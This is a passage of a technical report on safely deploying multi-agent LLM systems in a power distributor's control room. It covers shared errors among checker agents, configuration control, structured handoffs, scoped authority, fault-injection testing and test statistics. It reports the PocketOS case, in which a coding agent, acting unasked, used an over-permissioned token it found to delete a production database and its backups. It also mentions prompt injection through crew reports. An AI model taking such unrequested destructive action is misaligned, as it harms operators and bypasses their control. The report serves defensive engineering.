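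This could easily happen in the distributor's control room. Suppose three agents review each plan, and all can see that the neighbouring feeder has spare capacity, but only one has read a crew's report that a joint on that feeder is damaged. If the other two speak first and recommend the transfer, the third may go along with them or mention the joint only in passing. If each agent had to fill in a form listing the facts against the plan before any agent gave a verdict, the damaged joint would be harder to overlook.

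### Comparing the remedies

No remedy deals with every cause of false consensus.

| Remedy | Agents that err alike | Agents that persuade each other |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Helps somewhat | Helps little |
| Different data | Helps if the fault is in the shared data | Helps if an agent trusts its own data over a colleague's verdict |
| Blind first answers | No help | Helps |
| Assigned dissenter | No help unless it has other evidence | Often helps, sometimes backfires |
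| Rule-based or physical check | Helps for the faults it covers | Helps, because it ignores opinions |
| Human review | Helps if the person sees the original evidence | Helps if the person decides before seeing the agents' verdicts |

There is only modest evidence that using different models helps, though it is usually the first remedy people think of. Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that changing developer removes only part of the overlap in errors. The agents that spent four days looking for the invented contact list in the AI Village came from more than one company. Reid and colleagues describe mixing models as a real but limited barrier. It is most useful against quirks of a single model, such as a phrase it consistently misreads.

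In the invented case, using different data would have helped more than using a different model. A second copy of the same model could have checked the cable's rating if it had been given the equipment records, but a different model given only the summary could not have. This conclusion comes from how the case was set up, not from an experiment.

The operator obtains blind first answers by recording each agent's verdict before it can see anyone else's. Reid and colleagues recommend this, along with varying the order in which agents contribute. Recording the first verdicts takes little effort. If the agents then discuss the plan, they can still correct mistakes, and the operator can use the record to see which agents changed their verdict and in which direction.

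An assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, has a more mixed record. Zhu and colleagues added one participant who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 still became noticeably more likely to keep their right answers, though the effect was smaller for two models that had conformed less to begin with. When Weng and colleagues had one of the six agents dissent, the larger Qwen2 gave up about 40 per cent of its right answers instead of 30. A dissenter also objects to sound plans, and without evidence of its own it cannot detect an invented rating.

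Telling agents to double-check their answers has equally unpredictable effects. After earlier rounds had built up trust in the other agents, this instruction cut the share of correct answers that Llama 3 abandoned from 44 to 23 per cent. It raised the share for Qwen2 from 31 to 45 per cent, because double-checking moved that model towards the majority answer. The distributor should test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

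Rule-based and physical checks are valuable because they fail for different reasons than an LLM does. A program that stops when a rating is blank will not continue because 400 amperes seems plausible or because someone argues for it. But these checks can use the same data as the agents. A power-flow calculation that took its ratings from the summary would have passed the plan, as the checker did. A rule-based program also applies only the rules that someone wrote, so it would miss a warning in a crew's free-text report.

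People know things that no agent does, such as that a certain cable always runs hot. Spiro found a hint that people may also share some of the models' errors. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas had a pattern similar to the models', perhaps because models learn from human writing. Five areas are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. Reviewer fatigue is a more immediate concern than these shared errors.

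### Measuring joint misses in the distributor's system

In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose giving all the agents the same test cases, including kinds of fault they probably haven't seen before, to see whether they fail on the same ones. They also list ways to measure how similar the agents' texts are, but warn that agents may express the same idea in different words. For checkers, counting the faults they miss together is more direct, and the distributor could do it as follows.

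1. Engineers collect faults from past incidents, near misses and their own knowledge of the network, such as a blank rating, an outdated switch position or a crew still at work on a line. They add sound plans, so that a checker cannot score well by rejecting everything.
2. They plant each fault where it would really arise. A blank rating goes into a copy of the equipment records, so that the summariser has the chance to invent a value. They save the faulty plans that result, with the summaries and records behind them.
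3. Every checker judges the same saved plans alone, seeing only what it would see in service.
4. For each fault, the engineers note which checkers missed it. They compare the number that two checkers both missed with the number they would expect from independent checkers, which is the product of the two miss rates times the number of faults.
5. They sort the joint misses by kind of fault.
6. They repeat the run with each checker able to see another's verdict.

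In this invented example, the distributor tests 200 faults, and its existing checker, which reads the summary, misses 20. The distributor is considering four candidates for a second checker.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same summary | 20 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Different model, same summary | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Same model, original records | 20 | 6 | 2.0 |
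| Program that recalculates from the records | 30 | 4 | 3.0 |

In this example the program is the worst checker on its own, because it cannot read crews' reports, but it is the best one to pair with the existing checker. A distributor that chose its second checker by individual scores would have rejected it. In the beta-factor model, a second copy of the existing checker gives a β of about 80 per cent, and letting that copy read the original records reduces β to about 24 per cent.

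The overall rate at which both checkers miss a fault can still hide a blind spot. Suppose 15 of the 200 faults were blank ratings, and the two copies of the same checker both missed 12 of them. Their overall rate of 8 per cent would look fairly good, but both would have missed 80 per cent of the blank ratings and only about 2 per cent of the other faults.

The sixth step separates conformity from shared weaknesses. Suppose the checker with a different model caught 176 faults working alone. The engineers then tell it that the first checker has passed every plan, and it catches 150. They should repeat the solo run, because some verdicts change by chance. If it catches 174 faults the second time, knowing the first checker's verdicts accounts for most of the drop, and the distributor should keep each checker from seeing the other's verdicts.

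This procedure finds shared weaknesses only for the kinds of fault that engineers thought of. To find weaknesses for other kinds of fault, the distributor has to learn from events in service. When a relay trips or a meter shows a load that the plan did not predict, every agent involved may have missed something, and the case should go into the test set. How many cases are enough and when to run them are questions for the testing programme as a whole.

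### What diversity costs

If 50 faulty plans reach the checkers in a year, the invented results imply that both checkers would miss about four if they are copies of each other, three if the second uses a different supplier's model, one and a half if it has the original records, and one if it is the program. Compared with a second copy, a different supplier's model would therefore prevent about one missed fault a year, and access to the original records would prevent about two and a half. That access would need only a read-only connection to a database the distributor already owns.

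The second supplier also brings more upkeep. The distributor would have two contracts, two sets of instructions to adjust and two schedules of model changes. Another company would handle data about its network. *Scaling Sameness* acknowledges that diversity may somewhat reduce consistency or efficiency. For example, if the two models tend to use different wording to explain why they returned a plan, the planner may respond well to one and badly to the other.

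A different model could still be worth paying for if one missed fault might injure a line worker, or if the remaining faults lie in how models read crews' reports, where neither the records nor a program can help. The benefit may also change even if the distributor changes nothing, because either supplier can release a new version, and two models that used to fail on different plans may begin to fail on the same ones. This could happen even as their separate scores improve, so the distributor would have to repeat the joint test after each new version, not just test the model that had changed.

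## Setting and controlling the configuration

A supplier's new model can invalidate earlier test results even if no one at the distributor changes a setting. The right to configure every agent is of little use unless the organisation knows exactly what is running and can restore what was running before. Engineers who run conventional control systems rely on a configuration baseline, the approved record of every setting that affects the system's behaviour. They combine it with change control, the rules on who may alter those settings and what they must check first.

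### What goes into the baseline

*Interagency AI agent guidance*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, lists what an individual agent has: a language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, a memory and outputs. The baseline for a system of several agents also needs entries for whatever connects them. Much of this is already in the dependency map, but the map describes the system as it was found, whereas the baseline describes what was approved. If the two differ, somebody has probably changed the system without approval.

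At the invented distributor, four people approve changes. The system owner is responsible for the five agents as a whole, the control-room manager for how staff use the plans, the security lead for accounts and access, and the data owner for the equipment records and other sources.

| Item | What the distributor records | Who approves a change | Change that forces a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, and settings such as randomness | System owner and control-room manager | Any, including one the supplier makes |
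| Prompts | Full text for each agent | System owner | Any |
| Tools | Version, and what each tool can alter | System owner and security lead | A new tool, or a new ability or output format |
| Memory | What an agent may save, for how long, and who reads it | System owner | Longer storage or more readers |
| Data sources | Origin, units, how often they update, how they mark blanks | Data owner | A new source, unit or way of marking blanks |
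| Permissions | What each account can really do | Security lead | Any widening |
| Identities | One per agent, with a named person responsible | Security lead | Two agents sharing an identity |
| Links | Every message route, shared file and database | System owner | Any new link |
| Message formats | Fields, units and permitted values | Control-room manager | Any change to a field |
| Limits on spawned agents | How many agents may start, and how long they may run | System owner | Any increase |
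| Monitoring rules | What raises an alarm, and at what level | Control-room manager | A looser rule, or one switched off |

Prompts have the strictest rule because small edits can have large effects. In the simulated clinic described earlier, calling one agent highly experienced was enough to reverse the verdict in all ten runs. Data sources need a looser rule. Retesting the system every time a new cable is added to the equipment records would be excessive. But a change in how the database records values can cause errors. If it starts marking blank ratings as 999, for example, the summariser may report that a cable can carry 999 amperes.

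The person who writes a change should not approve it. The security lead should be able to remove a permission immediately, because waiting for a meeting could be dangerous if someone has taken over an agent's account. But removing a permission can cause problems, such as a checker relying on the summary because it has lost access to the original records, so the distributor should test the system soon afterwards.

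Small changes also add up. Suppose the checker catches 90 per cent of faults, and each of ten edits to its prompt lowers that rate by one percentage point. Each drop is too small to notice in a test against the previous version. After the tenth edit, the checker catches 80 per cent of faults and misses twice as many as the original did. The distributor should therefore compare new results with those of both the first approved baseline and the latest one.

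### An existing standard for baselines

Electricity companies in North America already have to keep baselines for some of their systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the bulk electric system, broadly the high-voltage grid and the large power stations connected to it. One of these standards, CIP-010, covers configuration changes. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) sets out the next version alongside the text it replaces.

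The older version, CIP-010-4, requires a baseline that lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise any change that departs from the baseline. It must work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect and check afterwards that they still work. It has 30 days to update the baseline. For systems with the highest potential impact on the grid, it must also test the change before it goes live, where technically feasible. If it uses a test environment, it must record how that environment differs from the real one.

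The new version drops the five-item list. Companies must instead authorise any change that alters the behaviour of certain security controls, such as network boundaries, malware protection, logging and password rules. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved it in March 2026. Its order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), explains that a baseline alone does not suit virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that can move between servers. The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026*, although companies may adopt it earlier.

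The invented distributor could borrow from both versions. It has only five agents and expects to keep them, so an itemised list is practical. If it let agents start other agents, it could not approve every copy, but it could approve the template. The new CIP-010 similarly covers changes to the master image from which a company creates its virtual machines. The distributor should update its record sooner than CIP-010-4 requires, because anyone investigating a bad plan will need to know which prompt was in use that evening, and a record that is 30 days behind may not include it.

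NERC did not write CIP-010 with LLM agents in mind. It covers distribution companies only for particular equipment, such as automatic systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand to protect the grid, so the distributor's medium-voltage feeders would probably fall outside it. The standard is also designed to catch a different kind of fault. Suppose an edit to the summariser's prompt makes the summariser more likely to estimate missing ratings. The new version of CIP-010 would not require anyone to authorise the edit, because it opens no port and weakens no password rule. Under the old version, the prompt could arguably count as custom software, but a model on a supplier's computers is not installed at the distributor. Both versions require companies to check that their security controls still work, but not that an agent's answers are still right.

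### Handoffs that a program can check

In the invented failure, the summariser might have written: "The neighbouring feeder is healthy. Cable N7 takes 400 amps and is at about 240, so there is room for the 140 that are out." The planner cannot tell from this message which numbers somebody measured, when they were true, or that one is made up.

A structured handoff puts the same information into fixed fields, so that a program can check it before the next agent reads it.

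| Field | Value | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of cable N7 | Missing | Equipment records, entry N7 | Read at 19:41 |
| Load on cable N7 | 240 amperes | Feeder meter | Measured at 19:42 |
| Expected load of disconnected customers | 140 amperes | Load forecaster | Forecast at 19:40 |
| Tie switch | Open | Control system | Reported at 19:42 |
| People at work on the feeder | None | Crew report 118 | Written at 19:15 |
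| Remarks | None | Crew report 118 | Written at 19:15 |

The program first checks that every mandatory field is present and that each quantity has the expected unit. It then checks the times, and might reject a meter reading more than five minutes old. Finally, it looks for values marked as missing. Here the rating is missing, so the program holds the handoff and requests the figure from an engineer.

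Reid and colleagues give an everyday example of the same control. A contractor asks an office chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, it leaves the departure airport and cabin class blank, so the booking agent stops and asks.

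The form must accept "missing" as an answer. If a mandatory field accepts only a number, a model that doesn't have the number will make one up, which the field was supposed to prevent.

A format check cannot detect a false value that looks plausible. The summariser could wrongly write "400 amperes", cite entry N7 and give the correct time, and every field would pass. Only comparing the value with the record would catch the error, and that comparison would still miss a rating that was wrong in the record.

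A stronger design stops the summariser from writing the number at all. Reid and colleagues describe this technique as a way to protect confidential data. Agents work with placeholders, and a trusted program fills in the real values at the end. The distributor could use it for ratings. The summariser would write only "rating of N7", and the program would copy the value from the equipment records, so a rating missing from the records would also be blank in the summary. The summariser could still name the wrong cable, and the technique does not help with information that exists only in a crew's own words.

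Forms also lose information their designers didn't anticipate. If a crew reports a damaged joint and the form has no field for it, the warning is lost. So the table has a field for remarks and cites the original report, even though a program can do little to check a remark.

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs among the most effective controls against cascading errors. They cite GitHub's engineers, who attribute unreliable handoffs to missing structure rather than weak models. They also cite Barrak's experiment, but most of the gain there seems to have come from something other than the handoffs, so the measured benefit is less certain than the recommendation suggests. Still, a structured handoff form takes little effort to add, and without one a program has nothing definite to check.

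### Identity and authority

Suppose the distributor's five agents log in to its systems through one shared account. If an equipment record changes, the log won't show which agent changed it. The account also needs every permission that any of the five needs, so even the load forecaster can send messages to customers. If the security lead blocks the account, all five agents stop.

Each agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving every running copy its own identifier, because two copies of the same agent may do different things. They advise against letting an agent use the login of the person it works for. CISA and its partners want AI systems to appear in logs under identities distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

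Separate identities make it possible to limit the authority one agent passes to another. When the operator asks for a plan for one fault, the request might authorize the planner to read two feeders' records for an hour. If the planner then asks the checker about one cable, it passes on only the authority to read that cable's record for ten minutes. Each agent receives only the part of the requesting agent's authority that its task needs, so authority can shrink from one agent to the next but cannot grow.

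This remedies the confused deputy problem described earlier. If the planner tells the notice writer to announce that power is back, the request fails because the planner has no authority to send messages and so cannot pass any on. The operator who approves a notice must give the notice writer the authority to send it.

Authority can also expire or lose its basis while an agent is working, so a check at the start of a task is not enough. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. In the distributor's system, a program outside the agents could do the following before any notice goes out:

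1. It confirms that the request comes from the notice writer's own identity.
2. It looks for the operator's approval and compares the hash of the approved notice with the hash of the one about to go out, so that approval of one text cannot release another.
3. It checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
4. It checks that the switches and meters still match what the notice tells customers.

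The program has to make these checks immediately before sending. The delayed Enactor in Amazon's outage made its check too early.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The incident shows the damage that can result when a credential has too many permissions. Because only one agent was involved, it is not evidence about how errors spread between agents.

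The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. The security company Secure.com describes what followed in *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026). The agent looked for a way to fix the mismatch, though nobody had asked it to. In an unrelated file it found a token, a kind of key that lets one program give commands to another. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, its hosting company, but the token permitted any operation, including deletion.

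According to the founder, Jer Crane, a single command then took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. His timeline of the crisis covers 30 hours. Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* adds that the system did not ask for confirmation and that PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data from backups it kept elsewhere.

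When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises treating details from the chatbot sceptically, and a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted. But if those rules were in the agent's instructions, they did not prevent the deletion.

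Any one of several safeguards outside the model would have prevented the deletion or made it less serious. The token could have allowed only domain changes, or PocketOS could have kept it where the agent could not read it. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion. A recent backup under a different credential would have let PocketOS recover sooner.

The distributor could have the same weakness without knowing it. Suppose an old maintenance script on its file server contains a password for the control system. The baseline lists the summariser as read-only, but if the summariser can read that file, it can obtain the password and may be able to do much more than read. The security lead should therefore search for stored credentials in everything the agents can read.

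### Hard limits and saved states

A hard limit is one that software outside the model enforces, so it works whatever the model writes. For example, a program can count how often the checker returns a plan and pass the plan to the operator after the third time.

Limits on spawned agents need particular care because a limit on each agent does not cap the total. If each of the distributor's five agents may start three helpers, and each helper may start three more, the system can grow to 65 agents (5 + 15 + 45). Another generation would bring it to 200. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide ceilings on the number of agents running at once, the rate of their requests and the computing they use. They also suggest giving each agent a maximum lifespan, so that a helper does not keep running unnoticed after its parent has stopped. None of the distributor's agents needs helpers, so their limit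 should be zero.

A program that enforces a cable's rating should take that rating from the equipment records, because the limit protects the cable only if the rating is correct.

Saved states let the distributor return to a configuration that worked. They have to include the agents' memories and unfinished tasks as well as the prompts and settings, because restoring last week's prompt does not remove a false note from an agent's memory. The distributor should keep the saved states where no agent has permission to change or delete them.

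After being restored from a saved state, the agents have to read the network again before they continue. A state saved at six o'clock contains the switch positions from that time, so using it at midnight without an update could produce a dangerous plan.

### Network zones and independent safety functions

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a network into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Zones exchange data only through controlled connections, called conduits, so an intruder or faulty program in one zone cannot automatically reach the others.

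The distributor could use three zones. The control zone contains the switches, the relays and the computers that operate them. The agents run in the office zone. The control zone sends copies of switch positions and meter readings to a buffer zone between the two, where the agents read them. The agents have no connection into the control zone. CISA and its partners want operators to audit such buffers. The copies can be out of date, which is another reason to put time stamps in the handoffs.

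This also limits what an attacker could do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email. An instruction hidden in a crew's report might change what the summariser writes, but it could not operate a switch. It could still influence the plan, which the operator may then carry out.

For that reason, the functions that protect people and equipment should not depend on the agents. IEC 61511, a functional-safety standard for process industries such as chemicals, requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system also meets the standard's safety requirements. The same reasoning applies to a distributor's feeders, although the standard does not govern them. CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not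 meet the strict safety standards of such environments, so an operator should keep them separate from safety functions.

A safety function can lose its independence from the agents even without a network connection to them. Suppose the engineers in the hypothetical case review the relay's settings, read in the summary that the cable can carry 400 amperes, and raise the setting from 350 to 450. The relay still works without the agents, but it would now allow the overload caused by the number they made up. The distributor should check where each safety setting comes from, as well as what the device is connected to.

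### A new model under the old name

The next failure is also invented. Suppliers of hosted models often let customers request a model by a general name, which refers to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, or by a dated name, which refers to one particular version. The distributor's forecaster and notice writer use a dated name, while its summariser, planner and checker use the general one. By this time the distributor has introduced structured handoffs and lets the checker read the crews' original reports.

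One night the supplier points the general name to a new version. The distributor's own files have not changed, so a program that compares them with the baseline the next morning finds no difference.

The new version is better at most tasks but more likely to resolve an ambiguity. A crew reports "finished at pole 14, moving on". The old version would have put "unknown" in the field for people at work on the line, but the new one writes "none". Both are permitted values, so the format check passes. The planner includes the line in its plan. The checker reads the crew's report, interprets it as the summariser did and approves the plan.

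The distributor has a rule that nobody may make a line live until the crew leader has confirmed by telephone that everyone is clear of it. The operator calls and learns that two people are still working further along the line. The rule prevents an accident because it does not rely on the agents.

If the supplier had changed only the summariser, the old checker might have flagged the word "none". But the supplier also changed the checker, which was supposed to catch the summariser's mistake. The distributor had tested the old version for faults that the agents miss together, and those results no longer applied to three of its five agents.

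The distributor could have noticed the change by giving the agents the same set of test records every day. Suppose there are 40 records and the old version gets 5 per cent wrong, or two a day on average. If the new version makes many more errors, the next morning's results will show it. If its error rate only doubles, it will make about four errors a day, but the old version would make four or more by chance on about one day in seven. Over a week, the expected totals are 14 and 28, and the old version would hardly ever reach 28. A small deterioration could therefore take days to confirm, while the agents kept producing plans.

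Once the distributor knows of the change, it can switch the three agents back to the old version by specifying that version's dated name, if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise engineers have to plan by hand until the new version has passed its tests. The distributor should retest the three agents together and then the whole system, because the notice writer works from the three agents' output.

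### What contracts and local hosting can add

Using dated names everywhere is the simplest precaution, but it does not give the distributor full control. The supplier may still change the software around the model, such as the filters that block certain requests, and will eventually retire the version. The distributor would then have to move to a new version on the supplier's timetable, possibly during the storm season.

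| | General name | Dated version | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier change the model without telling the distributor? | Yes | Not if it keeps its promise, but the surrounding software may change | No |
| Can the distributor go back to the earlier version? | Only if the supplier still offers it | Until the supplier retires it | Yes |
| Who maintains the system that runs the model? | Supplier | Supplier | Distributor |
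| Does network data leave the distributor? | Yes | Yes | It need not |

A contract can fill some of the gaps. The distributor could ask for notice before any change, a period when both versions are available for testing, and a record of which version answered each request. CISA and its partners recommend adding a duty to disclose any sign that the AI may give improper advice, and clear rules on whether the supplier may train models on the operator's data. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's advice on the new NERC standards, notes that auditors may want documents overnight and may ask the supplier's own experts to explain its controls. It recommends writing this cooperation into the contract, because the electricity company must prove compliance even when a supplier does the work.

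A large supplier may refuse some of these terms, particularly to a small customer. FERC's order suggests a way to handle the terms a supplier refuses. The new standards let a company use an equally effective alternative if its system cannot perform a required action. FERC accepted this but was concerned that companies would grant themselves exceptions that nobody else saw, so it told NERC to set criteria and require reports. If the distributor's supplier will not confirm which version is running, the distributor could likewise write down the gap, name the daily test as its substitute, and report both to someone outside the team that runs the agents.

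With a local copy, the distributor can hash the model's files every day to detect any change, and can keep an old version for as long as it likes. But it needs suitable computers and people to maintain and secure them, and the most capable models are often available only through their developers' services. Running a model locally also doesn't prevent it from inventing a cable rating.

For agents that only draft and advise, a dated model version with a notice period and a daily test is probably enough. Local hosting becomes more attractive if the agents need network diagrams and asset inventories that the distributor does not want to send outside, or if the distributor could not cope with a forced model change at a bad time.

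## Testing the assembled system in stages

Even with the configuration fixed, the distributor has to run the five agents together to find out whether they work safely as a group, at first where a mistake would do no harm and later in conditions closer to real service.

### Why separate passes are not enough

Suppose the distributor in the invented case tests each agent alone. The summariser gets complete equipment records and copies every rating correctly. The planner and the checker get accurate summaries and calculate correctly. Every agent passes, but the system can still fail when a cable rating is missing, because no test gave the planner and the checker a summary written from an incomplete record.

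The distributor could add incomplete records to the summariser's test. That would show that the summariser invents ratings, but not whether the other agents would stop an invented rating before it reached the operator. Reid and colleagues (2026) add that some failures build up over several rounds of interaction, so a test of single questions and answers cannot find them.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much the connections between agents matter. The researchers gave teams of agents 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work, and blocked or damaged messages between the agents. When the agents worked in a chain, 3.3 per cent of the disrupted runs succeeded. Adding a direct line from the agent that gathered the evidence to the agent that made the decision raised this to 53 per cent. In a matched comparison, adding the line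 rescued 19 to 27 per cent of the failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

The test design accounted for part of the advantage, because the extra line carried a copy of the evidence from before the damage. A run with a correct answer could also count as a failure if the supporting evidence had not arrived. But both arrangements used the same models, so no one could have predicted the difference by testing the agents separately. Separate tests are still worth doing first, because they take few resources and show which agent needs repair.

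### Five stages

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simulation, an isolated test under realistic conditions, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. A control room has good reason to add a fifth stage, before the pilot, in which the agents work alongside staff but have no authority. The table applies all five stages to the invented distributor. A "dangerous plan" is one that would overload equipment or make a line live where someone is working. The thresholds are assumptions.

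| Stage | What the agents do | Evidence for moving on | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plan restorations on a software model of the network | No dangerous plan reaches the operator in 300 varied outages, and the system contains planted faults | A dangerous plan that no check stops |
| Isolated test | Replay past outages using copies of real records, gaps included | About the same failure rate as in simulation | A much higher rate, or a fault the simulator cannot produce |
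| Alongside staff | Plan for real outages while staff make and use their own plans | No dangerous plan among 250, some of them from a storm | A dangerous plan, or plans that arrive too late to use |
| Limited pilot | Draft plans for a few feeders; a second engineer checks each plan the operator approves | The second engineer finds almost nothing to correct | A dangerous plan that the operator approved, even if the second engineer stopped it |
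| Full service | Draft plans for the whole network | Results stay in line with the pilot | An incident of a new kind, or a configuration change that requires a retest |

When the agents work alongside staff, their plan may differ from the engineers' plan without being wrong, so another engineer should compare the two without knowing who wrote which. This stage shows whether the agents can keep up with real events. It does not show whether an operator would notice a bad plan, because nobody is relying on the agents yet. The pilot is the first chance to test that in real operation.

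When a system fails, testers should return it to the earliest stage where they can reproduce the failure. If the summariser misreads an abbreviation in a crew's report during the pilot, the engineers add that report to the isolated test, correct the fault and repeat the stages from there. Reid and colleagues also advise investigating any discrepancy between stages before moving on, which would include unexpectedly good results.

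The later stages are more realistic but provide fewer cases. At 1,000 plans a year, three months of running alongside staff would produce about 250, and a six-month pilot on a tenth of the network about 50. The distributor therefore needs simulation to measure rare failures, and the later stages to check whether the simulation was realistic.

### Planting faults

Waiting for faults to occur by chance would take too long, so testers plant them, a practice known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the practice to single LLM agents and traces it to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its live systems. An electricity distributor should plant faults only in simulation and the isolated test. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues suggests planting them in handoffs, memory, data retrieval, tools and outside services.

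The distributor might begin with these five.

| Fault | What the testers do | The system contains it if | Physical result to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Send a load of 240 amperes as 0.24, its value in kiloamperes | A check rejects the value, or the plan stops before approval | Highest current on the cable |
| Stale sensor reading | Freeze a meter at its 3 a.m. value but keep updating the time stamp | The operator learns that the reading is frozen before approving the plan | Size and length of the overload |
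| Missing agent | Stop the checker halfway through a plan | No plan reaches the operator marked as checked, and an alarm sounds within a minute | Extra minutes without supply |
| Contradictory tools | Make the control system show a switch as open and a crew report show it as closed | The plan waits, and the operator sees both reports | Whether a line becomes live where people are working |
| Confident false report | Replace a blank rating with "400 amperes", citing the correct record | The plan stops before approval | Current above the true rating of 300 amperes |

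Testers should decide what counts as success before they run the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does this by pairing each planted fault with an expected response, such as giving a crashed agent's task to another agent.

They can then take four measurements for every fault. One is the share contained, which is the number of contained runs divided by the number of runs in which the fault took effect. Fewer faults may take effect than were planned. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment, but 318 never reached their target because the run had ended or taken a different path, and they excluded these from the results. They also ran each task without a fault to separate the damage done by the fault from failures that would have happened anyway.

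The testers count the affected agents by comparing each agent's conclusions with and without the fault. They need several runs in each condition because an LLM's output also varies by chance.

Time to discovery starts when the fault enters the system. Reid and colleagues propose measuring how long a manager takes to trace a failure back to the one wrong figure that caused it. The distributor should also record when anyone first notices a problem, and whether this is before or after the operator switches. It should count runs in which nobody finds the fault separately. If people find the fault after two minutes in eight runs and never find it in two, an average of two minutes is misleading because it leaves out the two failures.

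To measure the physical consequences, the testers carry out the resulting plan on the simulated network and calculate currents, voltages and the number of customers without supply. They should also do this for plans that a check stopped, to find out what would have happened without the check.

### Which faults go unnoticed

Published experiments suggest that the missing agent will be the easiest of the five faults to contain. When Zhou and colleagues blocked or delayed the final handoff of evidence, every resulting failure with complete records gave an immediate sign of a problem. When they removed part of a message and delivered the rest, 76 per cent of the failures gave no such sign.

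Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar pattern in single agents. They recorded what an agent's tools returned, then replayed the same task with one response changed. They tested five agents, built on four models, with ten scenarios for each kind of fault. On average, the agents handled 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios correctly when a tool timed out, reported an error, refused access or changed its format, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, even though the response included the year.

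Letting the weakest agent retry a failed request raised its score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but no remedy the researchers tried raised its score on stale data above about four. Retrying doesn't help when the tool returns the same plausible value again.

The tests included small models such as GPT-4.1 mini, so newer agents may do better. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating those results as a hypothesis. They also introduced only one fault at a time. The distributor should test combinations, such as a frozen meter while the checker is missing, because a storm could easily cause both.

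*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that automates part of this work by planting faults in model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool does not yet cover memory faults, so the distributor's engineers would have to plant a false rating in the summariser's notes by hand to test its effects. Users also have to compare the records of the runs themselves.

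### How many runs are enough

Even if no dangerous plan reaches the operator in 300 simulated outages, the failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound because, at any higher rate, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

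| Independent runs | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |

At 1,000 plans a year, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean ten dangerous plans annually. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the distributor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs, and the distributor has to choose between the two tests before testing starts. If engineers change the system after a failure, the count starts again.

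The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the distributor simulates 30 outages ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 situations. If each outage ended the same way every time, the 300 runs would give no more information than 30, and the upper bound would be 9.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues, who ran each combination three times, allowed for this by treating all the runs of one task as a group when they calculated their margins of error. The distributor can repeat an outage to measure how much chance affects the outcome, but it has to simulate different outages to learn how the system copes with variety.

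Planting faults can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose 2 per cent of plans involve a cable with a blank rating, and the distributor wants to show that blank ratings lead to a dangerous plan reaching the operator in fewer than 1 in 1,000 plans. This will be true if fewer than 5 per cent of plans with a blank rating get through, because 0.02 × 0.05 is 0.001. The distributor can show this by planting a blank rating in each of 59 different outages, provided the system contains every one. The result holds only for that fault, and only if the 2 per cent figure is correct. The distributor must also add up the rates for all the faults, because ten faults that each cause a dangerous plan in 1 of 1,000 cases could together cause one in nearly 1 per cent of cases.

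### Multiplying by a safety factor

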